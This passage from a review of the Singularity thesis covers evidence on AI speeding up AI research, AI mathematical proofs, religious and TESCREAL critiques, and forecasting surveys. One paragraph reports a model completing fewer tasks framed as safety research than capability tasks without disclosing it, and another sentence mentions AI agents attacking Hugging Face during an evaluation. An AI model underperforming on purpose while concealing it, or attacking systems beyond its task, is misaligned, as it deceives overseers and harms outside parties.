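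Staff surveys are a poor guide to the total effect. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate such effects. In April, Redwood Research wrote in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast. METR's later findings make a large effect easier to believe.

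The amount of code written is also an imperfect measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a simple formula to estimate that this would multiply research output by 2.8, the square root of 8, if programming once took half of a researcher's time and can partly substitute for other research work. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation treats each new line of code as being worth as much as an old one.

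Research outside the AI companies suggests that AI may increase the output of finished software much less than it increases coding activity. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent and software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it. An AI laboratory has fewer of these obstacles than a software firm, because its researchers also use much of the software they write.

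AI may also help less with safety research than with making AI more capable, which would be dangerous. OpenAI reported in November that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 16 per cent of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when researchers described the work as improving AI's capabilities. When they described matching tasks as safety research, it completed about 10 per cent and did not say that it was doing worse. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching models to evade monitors. If gaps like this persist, AI will speed up the development of more powerful systems more than the work of controlling them.

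### Mathematics and algorithms in the autumn of 2026

AI's most impressive research results came in mathematics and computer science:

- On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of a Millennium Prize problem.
- On the same day it released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Anthropic posted its own refutation, after an internal Claude model found the main algorithm without human input.
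- In November AI contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859.
- On 24 November OpenAI proved with AI that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Decades of human work had brought the exponent down to about 2.37.

These results refute the claim that AI can only recombine what people already know. They also weaken one argument for Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario, which is that hard search problems always need exponentially more computing power. The time needed for 3-SAT may still grow very fast, since P versus NP remains open, but it grows more slowly than most experts believed possible.

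Results in mathematics are weaker evidence about AI research. A computer can check a proof step by step, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and find out immediately which ones work. Testing an idea for training AI may require training a large model, because an idea that looks good in a small model may fail in a large one. People may also disagree about whether the result is better.

The algorithms do not necessarily make AI cheaper either. Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, so a theoretically faster method could help AI train its successor, but only if engineers can turn it into faster software. For a matrix with 10,000 rows, n^3 is a trillion and n^2.25 is a billion. These formulas, however, leave out constant factors, which made earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 slower than ordinary ones for any matrix that a real computer could hold.

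We also don't know how long such results will keep coming. The problems solved so far may have happened to suit AI, and the rest may be much harder, or each new model may be able to solve more of them. People also contributed to these results. The committee of experts that accepted the Yang–Mills proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it.

### Faster progress and a runaway

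Experts still draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop where some saw a path to rapid acceleration and others saw an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In a letter of July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. The think tank IFP examined the letter and found good evidence of progress towards automation, but much less understanding of how far automation would accelerate AI.

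METR measured faster progress, which is different from progress that keeps accelerating. Suppose AI makes research twice as fast in the first year. If the speed then stays the same, five years will bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the speed instead doubles every year, to four times the old rate, then eight and so on, five years will bring 62 years' worth. Progress in the first year is the same in both cases.

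Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for a runaway. He expects automation soon because AI is better at the work than he had thought and is improving faster. For a runaway, better models must supply much more research labour, that labour must produce much more total research effort, and that effort must produce much better models. Davidson found strong new evidence only for the first step. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of experiments stops AI from speeding up research at all, but the shortage could still appear later.

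A direct test would be to keep the number of chips and people fixed and see whether progress kept accelerating. No leading company has done this. In a typical year, these companies have doubled or tripled their staff and bought chips at least as quickly, so any acceleration has several possible causes. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power supplies and other limits stop them, probably within a decade. If progress keeps accelerating after that growth slows, software will be the likely reason.

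Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the model abilities that matter most to AI research are getting harder to measure directly. Cunningham and his colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. Since that would be expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

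## The criticism that the Singularity is a utopian or religious belief

Many critics of the Singularity thesis say little about research productivity or chips and object instead that it resembles a much older belief. For more than two thousand years, people have expected the present world to end soon and a better one, without death, to replace it. Cory Doctorow, in *When the Singularity is More Than a Literary Device*, an interview with Kurzweil, admitted that he could not tell whether the Singularity was a technical or a spiritual belief system. Some scholars of religion think it is partly spiritual. Other critics see it as a political ideology whose promise of utopia excuses the harm that AI companies do now.

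### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the best-known religious reading of the Singularity. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Believers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in the popular books of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who proposed in 1988 that people could escape death by copying their minds into machines.

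Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, also compares Moravec and Kurzweil to ancient believers. The ancients blamed their suffering on the forces of evil, while Moravec and Kurzweil blame the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They trust evolution to bring the new world, as the ancients trusted God. They expect minds that run as software instead of angelic bodies, and they think such minds will "resurrect" the dead by simulating them. They count a good enough copy as the same person because they think a person is a pattern, not a particular body.

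Kurzweil's own words and actions encourage the comparison with religion. He has collected everything he can about his late father, hoping a machine will one day bring him back, according to WNYC Studios' *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*. He answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists, according to Fisher and Severini.

Geraci contrasts these books with attitudes in Japan. Shinto finds sacred power in rocks, trees and manufactured objects, and Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, though he did not claim that they would ever be conscious. Neither tradition led people to expect robots to end history. The contrast supports Geraci's view that a society's religious background influences what its people hope machines will do. Geraci says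 that his argument holds whether or not the predictions come true. He is concerned that religious hopes affect which research gets funded and how the public discusses it.

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who lost her Christian faith and then became absorbed in transhumanism after reading Kurzweil, has identified a more specific forerunner in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who died in 1955. Teilhard believed that evolution moves towards ever greater complexity and consciousness. He thought communication would join human minds into a layer of thought around the Earth, which would finally converge on God at what he called the Omega Point. In the 1940s he was already writing that electronic computers would speed up thought. Kurzweil's account of a universe that "wakes up" is much the same, but without the Christian God. Wiley (2017) compares the two men in *Theologies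 of Information*.

A direct link is possible but unproven. The most likely connection is the biologist Julian Huxley, who was Teilhard's friend, wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book, and popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. But two people can come up with similar stories independently, especially if both start from the idea that evolution has a direction.

*Existential Hope and Existential Despair in Ai Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), by the anthropologist Beth Singler, draws on fieldwork among transhumanists and groups concerned with superintelligence. She found some people who looked forward to a better life through technology and others who expected machines to dominate humanity. Both expected a break in history, so she could not tell from that belief alone whether someone would be hopeful or desperate.

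### How well the versions fit

The table compares four versions of the thesis with features that scholars of religion often find in apocalyptic movements.

| Feature | Good | Vinge | Kurzweil | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A break that is near | Probably before 2000 | 2005 to 2030 | 2045, after gradual change | Near, but at no fixed date |
| Salvation or damnation | Survival; later, extinction | Either, or something stranger | Mostly salvation | Salvation at first; now extinction unless people stop |
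| New bodies | No | Possible, not essential | Central | Not part of his case for danger |
| An elect who know | No | No | No, since anyone may merge | A few who reason well enough to see the danger |
| A guaranteed outcome | Not in 1965 | Yes, if it is technically possible | Yes | No |

Kurzweil fits Geraci's account best, as expected, since Geraci built it around Kurzweil and Moravec. The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, who in his bestselling books interpreted current events as signs of Christ's return. I. J. Good hardly fits the account, because his argument includes neither new bodies nor a chosen few.

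The criticism is harder to apply to Yudkowsky. His early hopes for the Singularity had a religious flavour, but in his later work nobody guarantees justice. God in the Book of Revelation separates the faithful from the wicked, whereas a machine with the goal of making paperclips would kill both. Yudkowsky told Scientific American that people were working to "an unknown deadline", so his prediction is less precise about timing than most prophecies.

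One idea from Yudkowsky's community has damnation and an elect. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. The threat could work only on those who had heard of it. Singler and others have compared "Roko's basilisk" to Pascal's Wager, the argument that people should believe in God because they risk an infinite loss if they don't. Yudkowsky deleted the post and later said he had not found the argument convincing, and few rationalists seem to have accepted it.

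Some believers do not mind the comparison with religion. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, holds in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) that the Singularity is not itself a religion but is compatible with religious views. Some Christian scholars see more conflict. According to Geraci and Robinson, the theologian Noreen Herzfeld argued in 2002 that the promised life in machines was at odds with most Christian ideas of transcendence.

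### Whether belief in the Singularity rests on faith

Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors argued in 2012 that people who believe in an intelligence explosion are fideists, meaning that they rely on faith where they lack reasons. They compared the Singularity to the miracles of Christianity, since each is a momentous event that nobody alive has seen and that is far away in time. A person could deduce such an event from premises that are certain or infer it from strong enough evidence, but Bringsjord and his co-authors found neither kind of argument for an intelligence explosion. They did not conclude that the Singularity would never come.

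"Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic" includes an argument Bringsjord also made against Chalmers, that human minds might compute things no ordinary computer can. That possibility makes an intelligence explosion uncertain, but it doesn't show that believing there is a serious chance of one requires faith. People can estimate sea levels in 2100 from evidence, even though those are also important, unseen and some way off.

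Vinge answered that pure deduction is of little use outside mathematics, and that nobody can run controlled experiments on the future of technology. Planners therefore have to write several scenarios, he said, and watch for signs of which one is coming true. He did not mind a little faith among entrepreneurs, because without it there would be fewer failures but also fewer inventions.

Bringsjord and his co-authors themselves proposed watching for a machine that writes a program when given a simple function in mathematical notation. Vinge thought the computers of 2012 could probably do this, and language models now do it routinely. This ability is a long way from an intelligence explosion, but someone who takes the possibility more seriously in 2026 than in 2012 because of such results is responding to evidence.

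### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a more political criticism. Gebru is a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. Torres is a philosopher who was once a longtermist and, as they put it in Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a "true believer". In an April 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, the two asked why so many organisations want to build AGI, and attributed it to a "bundle" of seven ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. They had coined the acronym while Torres was editing a series on eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*.

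The dates below come from Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper.

| Ideology | Starting point | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Huxley's 1957 essay | People should use technology to go beyond their biology |
| Extropianism | Extropy Institute, 1988 | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, helped by free markets |
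| Singularitarianism | The word, 1991 | The Singularity is coming, and people should help it go well |
| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel's manifesto, 2010 | Future minds should spread through the universe and re-engineer it |
| Rationalism | LessWrong, 2009 | People can learn to reason better, above all about AI |
| Effective altruism | Centre for Effective Altruism, 2011 | People should calculate how to do the most good |
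| Longtermism | Oxford, late 2010s | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to eugenics, a word that the English scientist Francis Galton coined in 1883. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. California's eugenics programme forcibly sterilised people from 1909 to 1979. Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the human species could "transcend itself", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. By the 1990s genetic engineering had made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres call the movement that welcomed this prospect a second wave of eugenics.

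Transhumanists reply that they want parents and patients to choose freely, whereas the earlier eugenicists used state power. This is a large moral difference, but Gebru and Torres doubt that it is enough, because they find the old attitudes in the new movement. In a 1996 message to the Extropians, Nick Bostrom wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised and repudiated the message in 2023, but critics complained that the apology left open whether genes explain differences between groups. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal scoring scheme that took points away from a candidate with an IQ of 100.

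The paper's other evidence concerns people and money. Yudkowsky and Bostrom each belong to several of the seven movements. Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early backers of DeepMind. Anthropic raised $704 million within about a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

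This evidence supports some of the links much better than others. Huxley connects transhumanism to eugenics directly, but effective altruism began with charities for the global poor, and Good's argument for the intelligence explosion shows no influence from either. Funding is also a poor guide to what people want. Globaia lists a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant under Musk's company xAI, but the grant went to the Center for AI Safety, whose director advises xAI. In November 2026 that centre organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe. Donors in the same circle have therefore funded both AI companies and their opponents.

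### Utopia and present harm

Gebru and Torres argue that adherents of the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies justify building AGI by promising paradise, and use the threat of doom to argue that only the right people should build it. Ahmed (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, adopts this analysis and adds that the utopia is not for everyone, because its picture of humanity leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

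The harms are well documented. In 2023 Time reported that Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The same year, researchers found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images used to train image generators. A small company that translates Ethiopian languages said investors had backed out because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, though the two companies' models did badly in those languages.

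It is harder to establish that utopian beliefs *caused* these harms. Clothing companies underpay distant workers without holding any theory of the far future, and competition for profit could explain much of what AI companies do. People's responses to questions about present harms are better evidence. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, when asked about problems such as biometric surveillance, answered that once people are extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't justify neglecting surveillance in the meantime.

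*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes similar arguments about sacrifice and describes Andreessen's demand for speed as a longtermist obligation. The longtermist label doesn't fit him well, because the deaths he wants AI to prevent are from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, and most of the victims would be people alive now or in the near future. But people can use a promise of near-term benefits to excuse harm as easily as a promise about the distant future.

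### Systems with a defined purpose

Instead of AGI, Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-scoped" systems, which have a defined job. If a hospital wants a program that finds breast cancer in scans, engineers can specify which machines and patients it must handle, collect 10,000 scans with known results, and count how many cancers it misses. Nobody can design such a test for a system that is supposed to do any task, because nobody can list the situations in which people will use it. The paper's abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, opens with this argument.

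Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in 2022 for tasks such as summarising research papers and solving mathematical problems. Users soon got it to produce confident-sounding nonsense about subjects such as crushed glass, and Meta withdrew the public version after three days.

This is the best argument in the paper, and it does not depend on the history of eugenics. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how useful a system with one job can be, and biologists could check its predictions against shapes they had already measured. Developers of general systems can reply that a hospital can test a general model on scans too. But the hospital would learn little from that test about what the model will do elsewhere, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while they were supposed to be taking an evaluation.

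Giving up general systems would mean losing some useful discoveries, however. The Claude model that found the main algorithm for Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is from a family the company sells for all kinds of work. A narrower program might have found it, but nobody had built one that did.

### Replies to Gebru and Torres

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, accused users of the acronym of conspiracy thinking. They argued that these critics had presented a loose collection of philosophies as a plot by Silicon Valley's elite and ignored the left wing of each one. Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, is himself a counterexample to the idea that the collection is reactionary. He and Sennesh agreed with some criticism of technology billionaires, but they wanted the left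 to develop its own vision of the future. They were still asking what was wrong with the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

"Conspiracy" is too strong a word for the 2024 paper, because Gebru and Torres cite published writings and known investments, and they accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views. The charge is fairer against anyone who treats a person's link to one of the seven movements as proof that the person believes in the other six.

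Ozy Brennan makes a more damaging objection in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, which is that calling someone a "TESCREAList" doesn't tell you what they want done about AI, the thing a government would most like to know. The bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who wants AI research stopped, and Andreessen, who thinks that slowing it will kill people. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and so is closer to Yudkowsky on this question than Andreessen is.

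Brennan grants that the label has some use. A medieval peasant who heard American Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice that they agreed on a lot, such as elections and free speech. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that minds descended from ours should spread to the stars. An outsider who doesn't know these assumptions will find their quarrel hard to follow.

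Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, and calling people who worry about AI utopians does not help to settle it. Ord's estimates make AI a hundred times as dangerous as climate change. Anyone who accepts them will worry more about AI, even if they care only about people alive today, while anyone who finds his figure for AI absurd will see a campaign to prevent extinction by AI as a distraction.

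Brennan also directs the charge of utopianism at Torres, who has written that people should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". For most of history, about half of all children died before the age of 15, and Brennan points out that technology and economic growth changed this. Brennan allows that Torres may not have meant the sentence literally. Even if Torres did, that would not affect Gebru and Torres's argument about testing unscoped systems, since they want people to build better-defined technology, not to stop building it.

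### Becker and the promise of endless growth

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, brought many of these criticisms to a general audience in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He describes an "ideology of technological salvation" among technology billionaires. In this ideology, technology can solve every problem, growth and therefore profit will never end, and people can escape ordinary limits, including death. Unlike most of the scholars of religion, Becker also argues that these promises are bad science. Mars, for example, has toxic soil, dangerous radiation and almost no air, so it would be a poor refuge even from a ruined Earth.

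Simple arithmetic supports him about endless growth. The world uses about 2 × 10^13 watts of power, and the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26. If energy use grows tenfold every century, or 2.3 per cent a year, it will equal the Sun's entire output in about 1,300 years and that of all the stars in the Milky Way about 1,100 years later. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so people could not have reached most of those stars by then, and growth at that rate would have to stop sooner.

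But a limit more than a thousand years away would not prevent a Singularity in 2045, or an intelligence explosion that improves software a thousandfold and then ends. Becker is also sceptical about superintelligence, but the evidence against his view has grown since he wrote. Nobody is closer to living on Mars than in 2025, but AI has gone from helping mathematicians to proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations.

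### *Deep Utopia*

Most people who promise a good Singularity are vague about life afterwards. Bostrom, who once avoided the word "Singularity" because of its millenarian connotations, wrote a book about that life, *Deep Utopia* (2024). He assumes that AI is safe, that people govern themselves well, and that technology can do everything physically possible, and he asks what people would then have left to live for.

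The obvious worry is unemployment, which Bostrom calls shallow redundancy. People without jobs could still raise children, keep fit or learn a language. In what he calls deep redundancy, those efforts would still be possible but would lose their point too, because they would no longer be necessary for the result. A robot may be a better parent, a pill may replace exercise, and a machine may put fluent Japanese straight into the brain.

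Bostrom thinks much of value would remain. People could feel intense pleasure, have rich experiences and do things for their own sake. They could also invent purposes, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some tasks would still need a particular person, because a friend may want you, rather than your machine, to remember a birthday.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is openly utopian, but it does not fit the charge that utopians promise paradise to excuse harm. Bostrom asks what would follow if everything went well, without predicting that it will, and he describes a future that is stranger and less certainly good than Kurzweil's. The less sure people are that they would enjoy such a future, the weaker their case for making others suffer to reach it. But Bostrom says little about who would be harmed in reaching it, which is Gebru and Torres's main concern.

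### What the origin of a belief can show

Even if the critics' histories are right in every detail, it does not follow that the Singularity will never happen. Philosophers call judging whether a belief is true by where it came from the genetic fallacy. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea because it sounded like the Book of Genesis, but astronomers later found the faint radiation left over from the universe's hot early period. Similarly, Galton invented the statistical method of regression while studying heredity, and epidemiologists now use it without endorsing his eugenics.

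The origin of a belief can still affect how much weight other people should give it. Suppose you think a Singularity this century has a 10 per cent chance, and then learn that a well-informed friend expects one. If your friend would be twice as likely to believe this when it is true as when it is false, your estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. But if your friend longs to live for ever and would believe it whether or not it was true, the belief is no evidence either way, and your estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

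People have long suspected that forecasters place the Singularity just early enough to save themselves from death. Kurzweil, for example, predicts it for 2045, when he would be 97. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked this suspicion in 2012 against 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found no such pattern. More than a third of the forecasters did expect human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, a habit Bostrom also noticed. This clustering is a reason to distrust the dates, but it isn't evidence that fear of death produced them.

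*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces Gebru and Torres's language about millenarianism to theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century. If religious origins refuted a position, they would refute Gebru and Torres's position too. Someone who finds talk of machine gods embarrassing may also demand more evidence for claims about AI than for claims about a duller subject.

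Hopes and fears have the most influence where people must choose what to count. Kurzweil chose which events were milestones, and scored his own forecasts far more generously than Armstrong's volunteers did. When a computer checks a proof, its owners' hopes don't affect the result. But whether such proofs are a step towards runaway growth in machine intelligence is still a matter of judgement, so people's reasons for wanting a particular answer deserve attention.

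## The criticism that the thesis is under-specified

Some critics object to the Singularity thesis because they think it is too vague to be right or wrong, not because of its religious overtones or its politics. People can say that the Singularity is near without saying what would count as one, how they arrived at their date, or what everyone else would be doing as it approached.

### What would count as a Singularity

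In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2020) observed that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as a single quantity by which any two minds can be ranked, although neither discusses intelligence at any length. Suppose one program can prove theorems that no mathematician can prove but can't run a shop, while another can run a shop well but can't do mathematics. Which program is more intelligent depends on how much weight someone gives each ability.

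Bostrom's definition of superintelligence partly avoids this problem, because a machine that beats people in nearly every field would rank above them under almost any weighting of those fields. But an intelligence explosion is a claim about how fast intelligence grows, which requires a unit of measurement. Kurzweil counts calculations per dollar, Solomonoff counted researchers, and Good gave no unit.

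The term AGI is similarly under-specified. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rainer Rehak describes AGI as a system with creativity, motivation, consciousness and emotions. He complains that its milestones keep moving, from beating the world chess champion to writing text. But his description would let sceptics keep moving them even after a machine could do every job on Earth, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

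Forecasters usually define the goal by the work a machine can do, but they differ on which work. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked experts about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They later thought they should perhaps have explained "most", and one expert wrote back unable to say what a typical human was. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked about machines that do everything better and more cheaply than workers.

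The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) forecasts when a system will beat nine in ten professionals at 90 per cent of their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the narrower point at which a company would rather fire all its human AI researchers than give up its artificial ones.

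| Forecast | What machines can do | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| Lifland and colleagues, 2026 | AI research without people | 2027 |

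A machine could meet the last definition and still be unable to install a kitchen. Two people who agreed about every future invention could therefore date the arrival of "human-level AI" 89 years apart if they used different definitions.

The institute's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the institute's panel agree that it exists. This rule establishes in advance who will decide, though it doesn't make the definition of AGI more precise.

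The thesis is hard to refute if it gives no date. If superintelligence has not appeared by 2076, a believer can still say that it is near. Chalmers's argument is also hard to refute because it holds only "absent defeaters", and almost any failure to reach superintelligence could be attributed to a defeater.

### Where the dates come from

Fisher and Severini divide believers into those who think AI will inevitably transform society and those who think this is only probable, and they put Bostrom in the second group. In *Superintelligence*, he set aside the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and relied on surveys of experts, including the one he ran with Müller. Fisher and Severini suspect that the surveys reintroduced the same ideas. If many of the experts had already absorbed Singularity thinking, their answers would reflect it and make it seem scientifically credible.

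They point out that only 31 per cent of the people invited replied, and that about 68 per cent of the replies came from conferences run by the pollsters. Müller and Bostrom published the results for each group, so readers can check how much this mattered. The first two groups in the table are the conference audiences. The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the chances of catastrophe are averages.

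| Group | Replies | Even odds of human-level AI | Superintelligence within 30 years after | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |

The groups gave similar dates for human-level AI but differed greatly on what would follow. The AGI audience thought superintelligence would almost certainly come within 30 years of human-level AI, while the most-cited authors gave it an even chance. The AGI audience also considered a catastrophe three times as likely as the most-cited authors did. Nearly half of the AGI audience named brain emulation as a promising approach, but none of the most-cited authors did.

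But not everyone who attended the pollsters' conferences was a believer. The philosophy conference had invited Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, as a main speaker. Also, 71 of the most-cited authors did not reply, and the table cannot show what they thought.

Other audiences have given very different answers. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting, 41 per cent of those who voted said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would take more than 50 years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similar was about 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. The two surveys used slightly different wording and took place more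 than two years apart, and people who attend an evening event on AI risk are likely to be worried about it already.

The 2023 survey, the largest of its kind, drew on researchers beyond the pollsters' own circle. Grace and colleagues invited researchers who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 took part. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded, half the rate that Fisher and Severini complained about, though response rates were similar across most of the groups that the organisers compared.

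The answers were unstable in other ways. Half of the participants gave the year by which human-level AI would reach a given probability, and half gave its probability by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied a 50% chance within 34. Participants also expected machines to be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Most of these researchers probably had no settled date in mind before they were asked.

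The survey also described an intelligence explosion without using the name. It presented the argument that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop might make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median participant gave this argument an even chance of being broadly right, yet the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of human-level AI was only 20 per cent.

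A bigger sample can't remove every bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field. Superforecasters, generalists with good records of prediction, don't have that professional stake. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, their median date for AGI was 2047, close to the experts' 2050, so enthusiasm for one's own field can't fully explain the experts' forecast. But the two forecasts aren't fully independent, because superforecasters read many of the same arguments as the experts.

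Surveys of predicted dates cannot show whether researchers borrowed the idea of an intelligence explosion or worked it out themselves. In interviews reported in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants, including at least one who disliked the term, discussed an explosion as a natural consequence of automating their work, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast. Some of the worry is also older than the Singularity movement. In a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in the early 1970s, about half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

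In a newer survey, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). People can hold that view without expecting a Singularity.

Fisher and Severini want historians, philosophers and political theorists to join the debate, because predicting AI means taking a view of how history works. That is sensible, but they go too far in saying that such questions are not open to scientific proof. When they wrote in January 2025, whether AI speeds up AI research was partly a philosophical question, but METR has since measured it. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who refused to forecast AI's effects more than ten years ahead. That limit no longer excludes the question, because some forecasters expect AI to replace AI researchers in 2027.

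### What people do in the meantime

Any predicted date for the Singularity depends on assumptions about how people will behave before it. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that many scenarios of AI catastrophe leave out how people will behave.

Jedlička examines two scenarios in detail. In Atoosa Kasirzadeh's, smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. In the other, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually replaces people in work, culture and government until institutions no longer serve them. Jedlička objects that both scenarios include feedback that worsens the harm but none that limits it.

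People would probably resist, as they have before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička imagines a future conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, for example, protects workers more than the United States does.

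People will respond to what they believe about AI, which may differ from what it is doing. If enough customers think a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, however sound it was. Similarly, if a company blames AI for layoffs that bad management caused, the workers may join a movement against AI.

Jedlička calls the extreme case a "social singularity", a break in society that occurs when people *expect* the technological Singularity and react strongly enough to redirect the development of AI. The social singularity could come first and prevent the event people feared, which would make the prediction self-defeating. Or people might ignore the warnings, and the technological Singularity would follow anyway.

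Most versions of the thesis do neglect the possibility that people would resist, but Jedlička makes a stronger case that they would resist than that they would succeed. He accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also considered a revolt and assumed that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. Strikers would lose their leverage in that scenario because employers would no longer need human workers.

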